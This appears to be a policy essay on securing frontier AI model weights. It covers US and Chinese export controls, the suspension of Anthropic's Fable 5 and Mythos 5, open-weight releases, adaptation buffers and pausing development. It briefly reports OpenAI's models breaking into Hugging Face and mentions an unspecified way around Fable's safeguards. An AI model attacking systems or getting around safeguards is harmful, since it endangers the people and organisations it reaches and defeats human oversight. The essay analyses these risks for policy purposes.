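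Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that the company considered minor. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. It ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

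Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that handing over weights probably counts as releasing technology, but that a customer who sees only a model's answers does not receive the technology. The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But under export law, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

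China's government also distinguishes between a model and its use. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

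### What has to be true for these policies to work

Keeping a dangerous model from others by controlling its weights works best when few parties hold them, somebody notices a theft, the thief lacks the computers to run the model, and nobody publishes an equally capable one.

The bureau wrote in 2025 that developers held their most advanced weights closely, and this is still broadly true. A licence could help by limiting how many foreign data centres have a copy, since two of the three complete models known to have leaked got out through people who had received the files from the developer or its customer. But it would not prevent a break-in at the developer's own data centre. The June order would also have reduced the number of insiders by excluding Anthropic's foreign staff, but the department exempted them for Mythos. Nationality is a crude test of loyalty, though. Herbig found 209 Americans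 who had committed espionage or related offences, and did not examine whether foreigners do so more often.

A government can punish a theft only if it knows about it. Deterrence, which the security leaders surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked as the top priority, also depends on detecting theft. Victims such as Symantec and the CIA were slow to discover their losses, so a foreign intelligence service that quietly stole a model might never face the threatened punishment.

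Countries without thousands of advanced chips could not train such weights themselves, and the 2025 rule relied on this. Stolen weights need no further training, and ten large chips are enough to run one copy of a 2-terabyte model. Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

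In November the US government tried to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on chips for foreign data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, a licence is required when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides such companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have enough memory for about 30 copies of a 2-terabyte model. A thief could therefore stay below the limit and still run the model for a small team of hackers. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to speed up AI research, would take far more chips.

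The assumption that nobody will publish an equal model holds for only a few months, since the best open models trail the closed ones by about four to ten months. The bureau exempted open weights in 2025 partly because no open model was then known to have passed the 10^26 threshold. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai made the weights of GLM-5.3 available for download in October 2026, as China's government proposed controls on AI hacking tools. According to AsiaOne, the draft controls exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

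China could still tighten its controls on AI models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported in July that officials were considering options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in the country. Chinese companies warned that tighter rules could slow innovation and lose them foreign users, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. If China stopped publishing its best models, everyone else would probably need longer to catch up with the best American models, and stolen American weights would be more valuable.

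### The argument for giving up on secrecy

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, a reply to RAND's report, Alec Muffett argues that protecting frontier models will become less important as the models improve. Muffett, a veteran security engineer, has watched people try to control the Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films. He thinks all three attempts failed, and considers Unix the closest parallel to AI. Universities needed the source code for research and largely ignored the legal restrictions on it. By about 1995 Linux, a free alternative, was good enough to replace Unix for most purposes, and companies that had relied on keeping their code secret struggled to compete.

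He advises giving the technology away and staying ahead by improving it faster than anyone else. He thinks a company that depends on politicians and lawyers to protect its lead will lose it, and that countries that embrace openness will benefit. He points out that less than two years after Meta's LLaMA leaked, people were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers.

Muffett is right that secrecy rarely protects a lead for long. Open models have come within months of the frontier, and China has benefited from publishing them. Openness can also help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, had helped contain the attack. The United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI at the time.

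But his examples are poor evidence that guarded weights will leak. Songs and source code were easy to copy and use, and their owners had already put copies in many hands. AT&T sent the Unix source to universities, whereas a frontier developer sends its customers only answers. An encryption method can fit on a page, so it is more like an algorithmic insight than a 2-terabyte file of weights. The developer of the 671-billion-weight model had published it, so that was not a leak either. The model shows how quickly good models become free to obtain and cheap to run. That is a reason to expect secrecy to lose its value, but it is not evidence that secrecy fails before then.

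Even a short delay can be worth paying for, as it is for games publishers whose copy protection holds for only a few weeks. By Muffett's own dates, the restrictions on Unix mattered for about twenty years, although copies were circulating for much of that time. A model's developer needs restrictions to matter for only a small fraction of those twenty years.

Muffett's advice is also mainly about competition. A company may well do better by publishing its models, but a government still has to decide what to do about a model that can help someone attack a power grid. The spread of encryption mostly helped people protect themselves, but a model that is good at finding security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and whichever side gets it first has an advantage.

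### Using the delay to adapt

Toner agrees that nonproliferation can't work indefinitely, but she wants to use the time it provides. She distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, which keeps moving, and policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Only a few companies can afford to train the best current model. But once a model has a particular ability, the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly. The hardware needed often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip within a couple of years.

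She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch large enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

The threshold in the 2025 rule shows the same problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace has continued, a developer in December 2026 would need only about a seventh as many calculations to match a model that took 10^26 in January 2025. The rule would not have covered the new model, even though its abilities would be the same.

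Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, or start preparing earlier by predicting which abilities will come next. Toner therefore supports limited controls. She thinks many advocates of nonproliferation privately want something similar, because they expect AI to advance so fast that controls would matter only briefly.

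The estimated leak rates favour this approach over permanent secrecy. If five companies each have a public leak rate of 0.04 a year, and leaks are independent, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of their best models leaks in six months. Over ten years the chance drops to 14 per cent. Leaks at this rate would shorten a six-month buffer by only about nine days on average. Open releases by competitors, which end the buffer for everyone, matter much more. Silent theft by a state is more likely than a public leak, but a state would usually have little reason to pass the model on to terrorists.

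It is less certain whether defenders can do enough in the time available. Anthropic expects most of its security overhaul to take about fifteen months. A hospital or a small water company has far less money and expertise, and may have only four to ten months to prepare. Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short, especially if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would protect society from an AI system that nobody could control.

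### Waiting until the weights are safe

Another position is that companies should not build a dangerous model until they can guard it. The best argument for waiting is that it rules out theft in the meantime, and nobody can recall a file once it has leaked. OpenAI and Anthropic are still about one level short of the security needed to stop a leading state's routine operations. Under this policy, a company would postpone any model whose theft could be disastrous, even one meant only for its own researchers. Anthropic took a milder step when it decided to delay its next main training run, partly to improve security.

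The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* opposes a halt, arguing that a treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and won't stop AI. This judges the treaty too strictly, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and many more could have built them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects more carefully that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant investment and even military confrontation. It adds that governments could enforce nonproliferation to some extent only because the weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

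The nearest equivalent in AI is a large cluster of chips. Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips for months, so inspectors would be much more likely to notice it than the copying of weights, which takes a few hours. A limit on training is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on possessing weights, although cheaper training would weaken it over time. The limit would also have to cover the main competitors, because if only one company waits, its rivals may build an equally dangerous model a few months later and guard it no better.

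### Which plans survive a leak?

| Plan | If the weights leak publicly | If a state steals them secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for weights | Fails | Fails, possibly without anyone knowing |
| Orders restricting who may use a model | Only law-abiding users lose access | The thief is unaffected |
| Staged release | Defenders lose the rest of their head start | The thief can attack before they are ready |
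| Controls on chips | Still limit large-scale use | Still limit large-scale use |
| Defences prepared in advance | Still work | Still work |
| Limits on what a model learns | The leaked model is less dangerous | The stolen model is less dangerous |

The order that shut down Fable and Mythos worked within hours because Anthropic held the only known copies. If a foreign state had already obtained a copy, the order would have taken the models away from everybody except that state. The order did harm even without a theft. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode, told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, that withdrawing the models also hurt defenders, who use them to find flaws in their own code.

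Staged release depends on secrecy for a much shorter time. At the estimated rates of silent theft, the chance that a given model will be stolen during a 30-day head start is between 0.4 and 4 per cent. Repairs that defenders finish before a theft also remain useful afterwards. Preventing unauthorised people from using the model is harder, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends also reducing the harm AI can do once it has spread. A patched server or a stock of vaccine works equally well whether the attacker stole, distilled or downloaded the model. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes adding AI that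 learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to anything unusual, such as fraudulent payments or malicious DNA designs.

Defences help only where people have installed them, as the WannaCry attack showed. Governments that rely on adaptation would have to check that hospitals and power companies have installed these defences, which is slower and more expensive than writing a rule for a handful of AI developers.

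Developers can also make model weights less dangerous by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. A well-equipped thief could still train the model on the missing material. Filtering is also less suited to hacking than to biology, because a model that can find and fix bugs already has much of the ability an attacker needs.

Staged release and customer restrictions do little about a model that a company uses only internally. Lawfare warns that some of the most serious future risks may come from such models, and a rival could gain the most by stealing one that speeds up AI research. Defences against hackers and epidemics would not remove that gain. Chip controls could reduce it by limiting how many copies the rival could run, but preventing it would require better security before the company trains the model.
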